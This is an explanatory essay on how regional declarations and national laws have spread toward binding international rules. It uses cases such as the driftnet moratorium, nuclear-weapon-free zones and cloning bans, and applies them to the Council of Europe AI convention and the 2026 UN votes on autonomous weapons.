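# How regional declarations and national rules spread before a binding international agreement on AI

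## Declarations, laws and treaties, and how rules spread between countries

Before governments accept binding international limits on a technology, they usually issue joint statements, pass laws at home, or make promises that cover only one region or one use. The halt to large-scale driftnet fishing on the high seas in the early 1990s, for instance, followed a declaration by South Pacific governments. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now at this earlier stage. Governments have signed declarations on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The European Union (EU) and several other jurisdictions have passed laws that bind frontier developers, the companies that train such models, but no treaty in force limits what those companies may develop.

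Whether a regional declaration or national law becomes a rule for everyone depends partly on what each kind of document obliges people to do and partly on why one government's choice changes another's.

### What each document obliges anyone to do

A declaration states what governments believe or intend. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, negotiators often choose that title to show that they are voicing aspirations and do not mean to create legal duties. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment is an example. But a document called a declaration can still be binding. The 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong is a treaty because China and the United Kingdom meant to bind themselves. From here on, *regional declaration* means a non-binding joint statement by governments of one region or by a self-chosen group of states. A government that goes back on one breaks no law,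 but it may suffer politically because critics can quote its own words against it.

The United Nations General Assembly gives every member state one vote, so a resolution that passes there by a wide margin has more political weight than a regional statement. A resolution on a subject such as fishing or AI is legally still a recommendation. The driftnet moratorium (a halt for a set period or until stated conditions are met) took this form. Provisions of a non-binding text can become binding over time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights had no legal force when it was adopted in 1948, but some of its provisions later became customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it.

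A national law can directly bind people and companies, including frontier AI developers, and courts can enforce it against them. Its weakness is that the legislature that passed it can repeal it without any other country's agreement. An EU regulation works in much the same way across the 27 member states.

A treaty is a written agreement, governed by international law, by which states or international organisations intend to create legal rights and duties among themselves. Here, *binding agreement* means a treaty that has entered into force. The duties fall on the governments that join, so they usually have to pass or enforce their own laws for a treaty to change what a company does.

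### From signature to entry into force

Once negotiators have fixed the text, governments sign it. Where a treaty requires ratification, as most large ones do, signing does not yet bind a state to the treaty's terms. It shows a willingness to continue and obliges the state only to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty. According to the United Nations guide, the time between signing and ratifying allows governments to win approval at home and pass any legislation the treaty needs. A state that never signed can usually accede later, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

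The EU, for example, took twenty months after signing to ratify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that governments adopted in 2024. It signed on 5 September 2024, according to the Dutch government's register entry for the treaty, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy*. The European Parliament then had to consent, which it did by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026.

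A treaty enters into force when it starts to bind its parties. Treaties with many parties commonly require a fixed number of ratifications first. Some also require ratification by particular kinds of state, or add a waiting period. Even then, the treaty binds only those that consented, so it places no obligations on a hold-out, meaning a state or firm that weakens a rule by staying outside it.

States can also narrow what they accept. A state can make a reservation that excludes or changes a provision's effect on it, as long as the reservation doesn't contradict the treaty's purpose. Some treaties also let a party specify the territory where they will apply. When Ukraine signed the AI convention, it declared that the convention would not apply in areas under Russian occupation until Ukraine regained control of them. Negotiators can also agree on general aims in a framework treaty and leave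 the hard, specific obligations for a later protocol, as they did for the ozone layer in 1985 and 1987.

### Four ways a rule travels

In political science, *policy diffusion* is the process by which one government's choice of a rule changes the chance that another adopts it. Gilardi (2016) stresses that diffusion is a process and not an outcome. Two countries can end up with the same AI law because they faced the same problem, without either influencing the other. Diffusion can also undo rules, when governments follow each other in dropping a policy.

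Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett (2007), in *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies*, sorted explanations of why policies spread into four theories. In *learning*, officials adopt a policy that seems to have succeeded elsewhere. A city may ban smoking after seeing that bans in other towns have lasted without ruining restaurants. In *competition*, governments respond to the economic effects of a neighbour's choice. An American state may hold down its welfare payments for fear of attracting poor people from the state next door. *Coercion* is pressure from a stronger body, as when the US federal government threatened to withhold highway money from states unless they raised the drinking age. In *emulation*, a government copies another in order to resemble it, with little thought about whether the policy works. A small town may adopt the nearest big city's ordinance for the sake of its image.

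These mechanisms are hard to tell apart in practice, because most of them would make a government more likely to act once its neighbours have. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tried to separate them with data on smoking restrictions in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. For each year in which a city had not yet passed a given type of restriction, they estimated how the odds that it would (the chance of adoption divided by the chance of no adoption) changed with other governments' choices, controlling for factors such as local income, education and the state's smoking rate. They tested each mechanism alone, then all four together. The last column below converts the estimates from the combined test into odds.

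| Mechanism | What changed around the city | Effect on the odds, tested alone | Effect on the odds, tested together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 10 percentage points more of the state's population lived under a similar local rule | up 49% | up about 38% |
| Competition | Many more people nearby, relative to the city's size, lived without the rule (one standard deviation) | down 33% | down about 26% |
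| Emulation | The nearest bigger city had the rule | about 3 times as high | about 1.6 times as high |
| Coercion | State law barred cities from making their own rule | down 94% | down about 94% |

The estimate for emulation shrinks most, because much of what had looked like copying a big neighbour was learning from cities in general. The effect of emulation also fades fastest. When Shipan and Volden used other cities' choices from two years earlier, their estimate for emulation fell by nearly half, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. Bigger cities also learned from others more readily and copied them less.

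Two features of the study limit how far its findings apply to countries. It measures learning by the share of people already living under a rule, which shows that officials had an opportunity to learn but not that they took it. And the coercion it found *stopped* cities from acting, because American states can override their cities. No higher authority can override sovereign countries in that way. Coercion between countries works through trade measures, sanctions and conditions on aid, and it is not on Gilardi's list of the mechanisms on which researchers agree, which includes only learning, emulation and competition.

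Research on countries also gives learning a smaller role. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons drew together a set of studies on the spread of free-market policies and found strong support for competition and emulation. They doubted that governments gather and process enough information to learn in the way economics textbooks describe. The two results can both be right, because smoking bans had measurable health effects and cities seldom repealed them, while the effects of privatising a state company are much harder to judge. AI laws are new and their effects are mostly unknown, so they are more like privatisation in this respect. If so, they probably spread early on more through imitation and worries about losing business than through evidence that the rules work.

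### When a standard tips

Diffusion research mostly tracks particular policies, while a related line of work studies *norms*, shared standards of how states ought to behave. In 1998, the American political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described a life cycle for norms. Campaigners first persuade a few governments, usually against resistance and with strong domestic movements. If enough governments adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point. Others then adopt it quickly, even without domestic demand, because they want to belong and be well regarded. Eventually the norm becomes so ordinary that people stop debating it.

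Their best-known claim is that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted it. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty countries, roughly a third of the states at the time, and about 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Around sixty states backed a ban on anti-personnel land mines by May 1997, and more than 120 had signed the treaty by the end of that year.

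Finnemore and Sikkink called the claim tentative and said that nobody had a theory of why norms tip or a way to predict when. Suffrage and land mines are both successes, so they don't show whether other norms stalled after reaching a third of states. In the land-mine campaign, some governments joined early because they wanted credit for leading, and opposition from great powers seems to have helped.

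They added a condition that matters more for AI than the fraction does. Some states are critical, meaning the norm can't achieve its aim without them. A country that neither makes nor uses land mines contributes little by giving them up, but France and Britain contributed a lot because they both produced them. For frontier AI, the United States and China are the obvious critical states, since most frontier developers work there. Sixty governments without any frontier developers could approve a limit on training without affecting how frontier models are trained.

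### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its members negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, and adopted it on 17 May 2024. Any country may join the convention (BABL AI, *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*). The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

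Parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention must apply it to AI used by public authorities or by companies acting on their behalf. They must also prevent AI from being used to undermine democratic institutions, and meet transparency and oversight requirements that include identifying AI-generated content, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*.

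Article 3 requires each party to address the risks from all other private activity but lets it choose how. The declarations in the Overheid.nl entry show different choices. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. The EU will do so through its AI Act, the regulation it passed in 2024. Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures".

The convention's exclusions matter most for frontier AI. Article 3 excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Its closest provision to a moratorium is Article 16, which requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI call for a ban or a halt. The convention sets no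 limit on a model's capability or on the computing power used to train it.

The convention is not in force either. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, and takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. On 23 October 2026 the register showed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which does not count towards the three because the EU is not a Council of Europe member. Even if four more governments had ratified the next day, the convention would not have taken effect until 1 February 2027. As of December 2026, its terms therefore bind nobody, and its signatories' only duty is not to defeat its purpose.

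As of December 2026, "no binding agreement" on AI means only that no treaty in force limits the development of frontier AI. A treaty about AI does exist, and older treaties on human rights and the conduct of war still apply to governments that use AI. A new treaty would not necessarily limit development either. A treaty that founds a body for cooperation, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization that China proposed in 2025, could require its members to take part without restricting any model.

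The convention's entry into force would have limited effect. It requires five ratifications, far fewer than a third of the world's states, so reaching that number would be weak evidence that a norm had passed its tipping point. Counting the EU as its 27 members, 47 states have signed, about a quarter of the UN's membership. China has not signed, and the United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified. The convention would have no effect at home on a developer in a country that had not joined, and a developer in a country that had joined could still train a larger model than any before it, because the convention does not limit model size.

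## How a Pacific declaration led to the global driftnet moratorium

Japan, Taiwan and South Korea had most of the large fleets that fished with driftnets on the high seas, so their governments were the critical ones in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. None of the three belonged to the group of South Pacific states that first called for a ban, in July 1989, but within two and a half years all three had agreed to stop this fishing in every ocean.

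### The fleets arrive

A driftnet hangs in the open sea like a curtain, with floats along the top and weights along the bottom. Crews in the South Pacific usually joined several nets end to end into one about 40 kilometres long and 10 to 15 metres deep. They set it in the afternoon and began hauling it in at about 2:30 a.m., according to Hewison's *The Convention for the Prohibition of Fishing with Long Driftnets* (1993). The crews were fishing for albacore tuna, but the nets also caught marine mammals, seabirds and other animals.

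Asian boats had fished the South Pacific's deep water for large albacore for thirty years. According to the US ocean agency NOAA, crews then discovered that smaller albacore gather at the surface in a narrow band near 40 degrees south, between New Zealand and Chile. Two American boats began trolling for them in 1986, and seven came in 1987. Japanese and Taiwanese driftnet vessels arrived in large numbers in 1988, and Hewison reports that the fleet almost doubled the following season.

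About 190 driftnet vessels were working in the South Pacific by July 1989, according to an estimate in the press report *S. Pacific drift-net ban soon*. New Zealand's prime minister, David Lange, said they would wipe out the fish within two to three years. The report put the sustainable catch of young albacore at 10,000 tonnes a year and the actual catch at 50,000. These figures came from one side of the dispute. Two years later, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO, 1991) wrote that the real impact of driftnet fishing had yet to be determined.

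No country governs the high seas. A ship there is subject to the laws of the country whose flag it flies. The island states could close their own waters, which reach up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, but they could not order a Japanese crew to stop fishing just outside them.

Australia estimated that Taiwanese boats in its northern waters caught 14,000 dolphins between 1981 and 1985, using driftnets 15 to 20 kilometres long. In 1986 it limited nets in that area to 2.5 kilometres, which led the Taiwanese crews to stop driftnetting there. Three years later, the regional treaty used the same length to define a driftnet.

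### From Tarawa to Wellington

Fisheries officials from the region met three times between November 1988 and June 1989. Their heads of government then discussed driftnets at the South Pacific Forum, the regional body of Australia, New Zealand and the island states, which met at Tarawa in Kiribati on 10 and 11 July 1989. In the Forum's *Tarawa Declaration on Driftnet Fishing* (1989), the leaders resolved to seek a regional ban, which they said might be "a first step to a comprehensive ban". They promised to do all they could in the meantime to keep driftnets out of their own waters, and to call an urgent meeting of experts to draft a treaty. They asked Japan and Taiwan to stop driftnetting immediately, and commended South Korea, which had already decided to stop in the region.

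Local officials acted too. Auckland's harbour board banned driftnet vessels from its ports in September 1989, although lawyers had advised that it had no power to do so. The board mainly wanted to push the national government to act, and the government soon prohibited driftnets in New Zealand's waters. The board withdrew its by-law in March 1990.

Representatives of 21 countries and territories met in Wellington from 21 to 24 November 1989. New Zealand's UN ambassador forwarded their communiqué to the Secretary-General. The communiqué described the Tarawa Declaration as the first formal international statement of concern about driftnets (Hercus, 1989, *Letter dated 28 November 1989 from the Permanent Representative of New Zealand*). They had moved from that declaration to a treaty in four months.

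The treaty, the *Convention for the Prohibition of Fishing with Long Driftnets*, requires each party to prohibit its nationals and vessels from fishing with driftnets in a zone running from 10 degrees north to 50 degrees south. Within its own waters, each party must also ban driftnet use and the transfer of driftnet catches between ships. Parties may also ban imports of driftnet-caught fish or restrict access to their ports. Hewison notes that an earlier draft made closing the ports compulsory. The convention needed only four ratifications and entered into force on 17 May 1991.

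Membership was open only to states and territories of the region and to countries responsible for territories there. The drafters wrote two protocols for other countries and invited Japan, South Korea and the United States to sign. As an incentive, they required any country that wanted to join the planned scheme for managing albacore to first sign and ban driftnetting by its nationals in the South Pacific.

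Japan refused to sign. South Korea said it would first need conclusive scientific evidence. Its boats had already left the South Pacific, so signing would not have affected its fishing there. But its delegates also said they feared that accepting a ban in the South Pacific would make it hard for their government to oppose one in the North Pacific, where its driftnet fleet still worked. Taiwan could not sign because most governments did not recognise it as a state, so the drafters instead prepared an exchange of letters with a trade body, the Taiwan Deepsea Tuna Boat Owners and Exporters Association.

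When the treaty took effect, it bound none of the three Asian fleets, but their driftnetting in the South Pacific ended anyway. The Wellington communiqué recorded that South Korea had withdrawn, that Japan had reduced its fleet and that Taiwan was reportedly about to reduce its own. But Hewison writes that the number of vessels tripled in the 1989–90 season. These accounts are difficult to reconcile, so it is hard to say how much difference the declaration made in its first months.

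### What governments traded in 1989

The Forum countries took the issue to the United Nations before they had finished their own treaty. On 2 November 1989 the United States, New Zealand, Canada and several Pacific and African states proposed a resolution, *Large-scale pelagic driftnet fishing and its impact on the living marine resources* (L.30; UN General Assembly, 1989). (*Pelagic* means in the open sea.) Japan submitted a rival draft. After informal talks on both, David Payton of New Zealand, a vice-chairman of the committee responsible, proposed a compromise on 11 December (L.81; UN General Assembly, 1989).

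| | L.30 (2 November) | L.81 (11 December) |
|---|---|---|
| South Pacific | Immediate ban | Gradual cuts, with a complete stop by 1 July 1991 |
| High seas in general | One moratorium by 30 June 1992 | Moratoria by 30 June 1992, which a region could avoid or later lift |
| Condition for continuing to fish | Agreement that the harm is preventable and that marine life is safe | Effective conservation measures, based on a joint statistical analysis |
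| Who judges | Not specified | The "concerned parties" with an interest in that region's fish |
| Fleets outside the South Pacific before 1992 | No limit on growth | No further expansion, starting immediately |
| Small coastal driftnets | Not mentioned | Explicitly outside the resolution |

The sponsors of L.30 gave up the immediate ban in the South Pacific and agreed to let each region's fishery be judged separately. In return they got a freeze on the growth of fleets in the North Pacific, Atlantic and Indian Oceans, which L.30 had not included. The escape clause was not a concession, since both drafts had one. The wording of L.81 was also milder. L.30 described driftnetting as an indiscriminate method that threatens conservation, while L.81 described it as a method that "can be" highly indiscriminate and that many people consider a threat to conservation. L.81 also lowered the estimated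 number of vessels from several thousand to more than one thousand.

Many developing countries had traditional driftnet fisheries close to shore. The drafters excluded small coastal nets from the resolution, so these countries' governments had no reason to oppose it.

The General Assembly adopted the compromise without a vote and with few changes on 22 December 1989, as *United Nations Resolution 44/225 On Large-Scale Pelagic Driftnet Fishing* (1989). It recommended that all members of the international community review the scientific data by 30 June 1991 and agree to moratoria by 30 June 1992, unless a region met the condition.

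A region could avoid the moratorium only if, by 30 June 1992, governments with an interest in its fish had jointly carried out a statistically sound analysis and taken effective conservation measures based on it. Those measures had to prevent "unacceptable impact" from driftnets and ensure that the region's marine life survived.

Japan could hope to use this clause to exempt the North Pacific, where most of its boats fished, but it could not meet the condition alone. A joint analysis needed the agreement of the United States and Canada, which also had an interest in North Pacific fish, particularly the salmon that hatch in North American rivers and then feed at sea. The clause put the burden of proof on the countries that wanted to go on fishing, so Japan would have no grounds for an exemption if the scientists or their governments could not agree.

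### From a conditional halt to a full one

The UN General Assembly (1990) adopted resolution 45/197 without a vote on 21 December 1990. The resolution set no new dates, but it asked all governments to carry out the 1989 resolution on time and stressed the freeze on expansion. The UN General Assembly's draft of November 1990 shows that the sponsors, Japan and 38 other governments, included these points because they were worried about reports that one fleet was trying to expand in the Atlantic and that some private owners were moving their ships to other countries' flags.

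The same draft welcomed one member state's decision to suspend driftnetting in the South Pacific a year ahead of the 1991 deadline. That state was almost certainly Japan, since neither South Korea nor Taiwan belonged to the UN at the time. By the time of the draft, Eastern Caribbean governments had issued the Castries Declaration of November 1989, resolving to outlaw driftnets around the Lesser Antilles, and the Atlantic tuna commission, ICCAT (1990), had passed a resolution supporting 44/225.

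The condition came up for review in 1991. That June, scientists from the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia met in Sidney, British Columbia, to review the North Pacific data, and governments drew opposite conclusions from the meeting. A document circulated at the United Nations that year claimed that the participants had agreed, species by species, that Japanese squid driftnetting had no adverse effect. But in resolution 46/215, the UN General Assembly (1991) declared that those who had reviewed the data had "failed to conclude" that the practice did no harm.

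The test had also become stricter. The 1989 resolution required measures to prevent *unacceptable* impact, while the 1991 resolution justified a moratorium on the ground that nobody had shown the impact could be *fully* prevented. Hardly any fishing method could pass the 1991 test, since almost all catch something unintended.

In October 1991 Japan proposed another text, the UN General Assembly's *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing and its impact on the living marine resources* (1991), which asked for further study and set no date for a halt. The United States and its co-sponsors wanted a complete ban by the middle of 1992. According to the Bangor Daily News' *U.N. bans drift nets*, a report from December 1991, Japan withdrew its proposal under international pressure and co-sponsored a compromise. The General Assembly adopted that compromise without a vote on 20 December 1991. It called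 on all members of the international community to do three things:

- reduce driftnet fishing on the high seas, from 1 January 1992, so as to halve it by 30 June 1992;
- keep fleets out of new areas and shrink the areas where they already fished;
- bring a complete global moratorium into effect by 31 December 1992.

The sponsors gave Japan, Taiwan and South Korea six more months. The extra time was probably very valuable because it let the fleets fish for roughly one more season at half their former effort. Scientific observers had monitored Japan's squid boats from June to December in 1989, which suggests that the season fell largely in the second half of the year. In exchange for the extension, the sponsors removed the escape clause, so the 1991 resolution has no regional exception and no condition that would let a government resume fishing.

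Resolution 46/215 is still only a recommendation, with no means of enforcement. Even so, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that by December 1994 governments at the UN were noting "substantial progress" in carrying it out. However, some boats had moved to other oceans, and some European fleets kept exemptions for several years.

### Why the three fleets gave way

Japan had about 450 driftnet vessels at the end of 1991, and Taiwan and South Korea had about 150 each, according to the Bangor Daily News. Most of these vessels fished for squid in the North Pacific, thousands of kilometres from the Forum countries. The three governments had ended driftnetting in the South Pacific before the 1991 deadline, but their later decision to give up a much larger fishery elsewhere needs explaining.

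The regional declaration partly explains the global moratorium. Governments cited it in the 1989 resolution, which set an earlier deadline for the South Pacific. South Korea's reasons for not signing the protocol show that at least one fishing government expected a regional ban to weaken its position elsewhere. But the declaration can't explain South Korea's withdrawal from the South Pacific, because South Korea withdrew before the declaration was made. The Forum countries also had little economic power over Japan. They could refuse access to their own waters and ports, but that was no great threat to boats fishing for squid off Alaska or Siberia.

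American trade law was a more serious threat, and it predated the Tarawa Declaration. The Driftnet Impact Monitoring, Assessment, and Control Act of 1987 required the US government to seek agreements on observers and enforcement with countries that used driftnets in the North Pacific. Any country that had not made an adequate agreement within eighteen months faced certification under the Pelly Amendment, a 1971 law that allows the president to ban fish imports from countries whose fishing undermines conservation agreements. The deadline passed on 29 June 1989, twelve days before the Forum's leaders signed the declaration. Japan, Taiwan and South Korea reached agreements with Washington that year.

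The threat of US sanctions also fits Taiwan's behaviour better than UN diplomacy does. Taiwan had no seat in the General Assembly and so took no part in its consensus, but it sold fish to the United States. In December 1991 a bill to make sanctions mandatory was pending in the House of Representatives. The following year Congress passed the High Seas Driftnet Fisheries Enforcement Act, which provided for closing US ports to driftnet vessels and banning imports from countries that continued to use driftnets. The Act came too late to have produced the UN resolution, but it gave governments a reason to comply with the moratorium.

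The 1987 US law, however, pressed for monitoring and enforcement, and Japan could comply with it and keep all its boats. Between 1987 and 1991, the demand grew from observers on ships to a complete halt. The Forum countries publicly demanded a halt in July 1989, and by November the United States was sponsoring that demand at the UN. Most plausibly, the Pacific states helped set the goal and the United States supplied most of the pressure. A single case can't prove this, because it doesn't show what either would have achieved alone.

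The observer data came partly from the same American pressure, since the 1987 law required monitoring. In 1990, 74 observers from the United States, Japan and Canada sailed on 74 Japanese squid boats. The law journal article *International Regulation of Driftnet Fishing* (1993) reports that these boats caught 7.9 million squid, along with 3.2 million pomfret (a fish), 252,900 tuna, 81,956 blue sharks, 30,464 seabirds and 1,758 dolphins. The boats made up about a tenth of the fishery. If they were typical, the whole Japanese squid fleet caught about 300,000 seabirds and nearly 18,000 dolphins that year.

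Campaigners' estimates were much higher. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a conservation group in London, said driftnets killed 100,000 dolphins a year, and the Bangor Daily News reported another estimate of 300,000 to a million. These estimates covered all driftnets, not only Japan's squid fishery, so they don't directly contradict the observers' figures.

The data also did not settle whether dolphin or seabird populations could survive losses on this scale. To judge that from a count of dead animals, scientists also need to know how many are alive and how quickly they breed. This uncertainty would have helped Japan under an ordinary rule, but it counted against Japan under the 1989 clause because the moratorium would begin unless the parties agreed that the fishery was safe. The bycatch figures therefore mattered a great deal, largely because governments had assigned the burden of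 proof two years earlier.

Campaigning is the hardest influence to measure. Salem Press' *Great Events from History* traces the moratorium to the work of Greenpeace, Defenders of Wildlife and other groups, and credits President George H. W. Bush's administration with lobbying hard for it. *International Regulation of Driftnet Fishing* likewise treats activism, non-binding declarations and diplomatic leverage as critical. In FAO's account, studies by environmental groups came first and governments acted later. Campaigners probably helped make driftnets a cause that American politicians wanted to support. But American fishing companies also wanted this result, because they believed that driftnets were catching salmon that came from North American rivers. Because politicians could please both groups with one policy, it is difficult to tell how far the campaign would have got without the industry.

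### Nuclear-weapon-free zones

Hewison notes that the Pacific governments modelled their 1989 driftnet treaty on the South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone Treaty of 1985. Much the same group of small states used much the same method against two practices of larger powers, but only large-scale driftnet fishing stopped worldwide.

Latin American governments had used the same method earlier, to restrict nuclear weapons. In April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis, the presidents of Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico declared that they would seek an agreement to keep nuclear weapons out of Latin America. The UN General Assembly welcomed their declaration that November. The resulting Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in 1967, forbids its parties to make, test, acquire or host nuclear weapons. All 33 states in Latin America and the Caribbean have joined. Southeast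 Asian, African and Central Asian governments later created their own nuclear-weapon-free zones, and together the zones cover more than a hundred countries.

The idea did eventually go global in one respect, when 122 governments voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017. The treaty entered into force in January 2021, but none of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons has joined it, so it has not obliged anyone to dismantle a weapon.

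The zones worked as regional agreements, though they have not led the nuclear powers to disarm. Argentina and Brazil, which both had advanced nuclear programmes, brought the Tlatelolco treaty fully into force for themselves in 1994. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China have all ratified a protocol promising not to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's parties.

Nuclear-weapon-free zones covered many states, but this did not help much because nearly all of them had no nuclear weapons to give up. The driftnet ban also began with countries that had no large driftnet fleets, but outsiders could put pressure on the countries that did. The United States could threaten to stop buying fish from Japan, and squid driftnetting was a small part of the Japanese economy. Nuclear powers consider their weapons essential to their survival, and no country has comparable leverage over them.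 The United States could also demand an end to driftnetting while giving up little itself, but it is one of the nuclear powers.

### Human cloning

Rules on human cloning went through the same early steps much faster. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. In January 1998 the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol that prohibits creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It took effect in March 2001 and was the first binding international ban on human cloning. That August, France and Germany proposed that the UN negotiate a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning, which means cloning to produce a baby.

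The ban on reproductive cloning did not extend to the whole world, although almost no government defended the practice and no powerful industry depended on it. By the reasoning that explains the nuclear case, extending the ban should have been easy. It failed because governments disagreed about a related practice, cloning embryos for medical research. The United States, Costa Rica and many others wanted a treaty that banned both, while Britain, Belgium and others wanted to ban only reproductive cloning so that research could continue. In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the question for two years. The Assembly later shortened the delay to one year, but the two sides were no closer to agreement.

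Governments settled for a non-binding declaration on human cloning in March 2005, which passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on them to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government that sees no such conflict in embryo research can read this wording as permitting it. Britain voted against the declaration and said its research would continue. The three driftnet resolutions were also non-binding, but all of them passed without a vote, and each fishing government had accepted their terms.

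The European protocol had avoided the same dispute by letting each country define "human being" in its own law. The Netherlands, for example, declared that it took the phrase to mean a person who has been born. Leaving the definition to each country made agreement possible among countries willing to accept different answers. At the UN, opponents of embryo research would not accept a text that left the question open, and the undefined term became the main obstacle to a global agreement.

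The driftnet negotiators kept their subject narrow by leaving out small coastal nets. If some governments had insisted on banning every driftnet, developing countries with coastal fisheries would have had reason to resist, and the talks might have failed as those on a cloning treaty did. In the cloning talks, governments that wanted a broader ban did not get even the narrow one that nearly everyone supported.

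### What a list of successes leaves out

The driftnet moratorium began with a regional declaration, and several other global bans may have begun with regional or partial commitments too. But a list of global bans has a selection problem. It leaves out the commitments that never became global, so it cannot show how often a regional commitment leads to a global ban.

Suppose regional groups had banned twenty practices and four of those bans had later become global. Someone who studied only those four would find that they all started regionally, but the chance of a regional ban becoming global would be only one in five. To estimate the real chance, a researcher would have to list all the regional bans, including forgotten ones, before checking which became global.

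To show that the regional step caused anything, a researcher would also need to know how often global bans appear without one. The United States renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, for example, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 with no earlier regional ban on those weapons. If global bans were just as common without a regional declaration as with one, the declaration would only be a sign that governments were already worried, with no effect of its own.

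Bottom trawling, in which a boat drags a net across the seabed, is a good comparison for driftnet fishing because the two cases are similar but turned out differently. Both kinds of fishing happen on the high seas under the same law of the sea, and both catch many unwanted animals. Barraclough, in *Seabed Trawling on the High Seas*, argues that trawling does more environmental damage than driftnets did, because the net tears up coral, sponges and other habitat. Campaigners asked the General Assembly for a moratorium on trawling in the mid-2000s. In December 2006 the Assembly instead asked fishing states and regional fisheries bodies to protect vulnerable areas of seabed, and trawling continued elsewhere.

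Barraclough points out that many coastal states, including Britain and members of the EU, trawl the seabed in their own waters. They had reason to be wary of a precedent against bottom trawling, much as South Korea was wary of the driftnet protocol. Large-scale driftnetting, by contrast, was concentrated in a few Asian fleets, and the country pressing hardest for a halt had little to lose. This suggests that evidence of harm and a public campaign are not enough to halt a fishing method when the governments that would have to apply pressure use it themselves.

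These comparisons have a selection problem, because driftnets were chosen as a case where an effective global ban followed, and nuclear weapons, cloning and bottom trawling as cases where none did. The four cases can suggest what helps or blocks a ban, but they can't show how likely a new declaration on AI is to lead to one. When governments sign such a declaration, nobody yet knows whether a global ban will follow, as it did after the Tarawa Declaration but not after the cloning protocol. The fair comparison is with all the regional statements that once looked equally promising.

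## Regional declarations on autonomous weapons and the 2026 Geneva decision

Governments in Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa have issued regional declarations calling for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and about 160 countries a year have voted for UN resolutions on the subject. No other proposal for a global ban on a use of AI has advanced this far. But a conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a decision to negotiate a binding treaty.

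An autonomous weapon selects and attacks its targets without anyone approving the strike. The person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where, as Anews, a Turkish news channel, explained after the conference. A drone that a pilot steers and fires remotely is not autonomous. Some autonomous weapons use no AI.

Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that the UN took up the issue of autonomous weapons in 2013, after a report by Christof Heyns, its expert on unlawful killings. Heyns asked every government to declare a national moratorium on testing, making and using these weapons until there were international rules. Governments chose to hold talks instead, which began in Geneva in 2014.

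### Belén, Port of Spain and Freetown

Costa Rica hosted the first of the regional conferences in the town of Belén in February 2023. More than thirty Latin American and Caribbean governments endorsed the Belén Communiqué there. They agreed to work together toward the urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, and said that people must keep meaningful control over the use of force. A month later, the leaders of the Ibero-American countries, a group that includes Spain, Portugal and Andorra, issued a similar statement. All 22 members of that group also sent a joint reply when the UN Secretary-General asked for governments' views, according to the list of replies in the UN's 2024 report.

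The fifteen-member Caribbean Community (CARICOM) issued a declaration at a conference in Port of Spain, Trinidad and Tobago, in September 2023. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) followed with the Freetown Communiqué after a meeting in Sierra Leone in April 2024. Both blocs' central request, like that of the Belén Communiqué, was for a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations.

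All three texts called for a global treaty. None proposed a regional ban, whereas the Tarawa Declaration had proposed one on driftnets. The governments that met in Belén, Port of Spain and Freetown had little leverage over the countries that lead in developing autonomous weapons.

### Four votes in New York

Austria led the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in the autumn of 2023, and governments have voted on a new one each year since. They vote on each resolution first in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member.

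| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the draft elements under discussion in Geneva, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiation of rules on autonomous weapons |

The full Assembly votes again some weeks later. In the first three years it passed the resolutions with 152, 166 and 164 votes in favour.

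Support has hardly changed in four years, but governments are now being asked to commit to much more. In 2023, a yes vote committed a government to little more than reading a report. On 29 October 2026, almost as many governments voted to negotiate. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus cast the five votes against, and that China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

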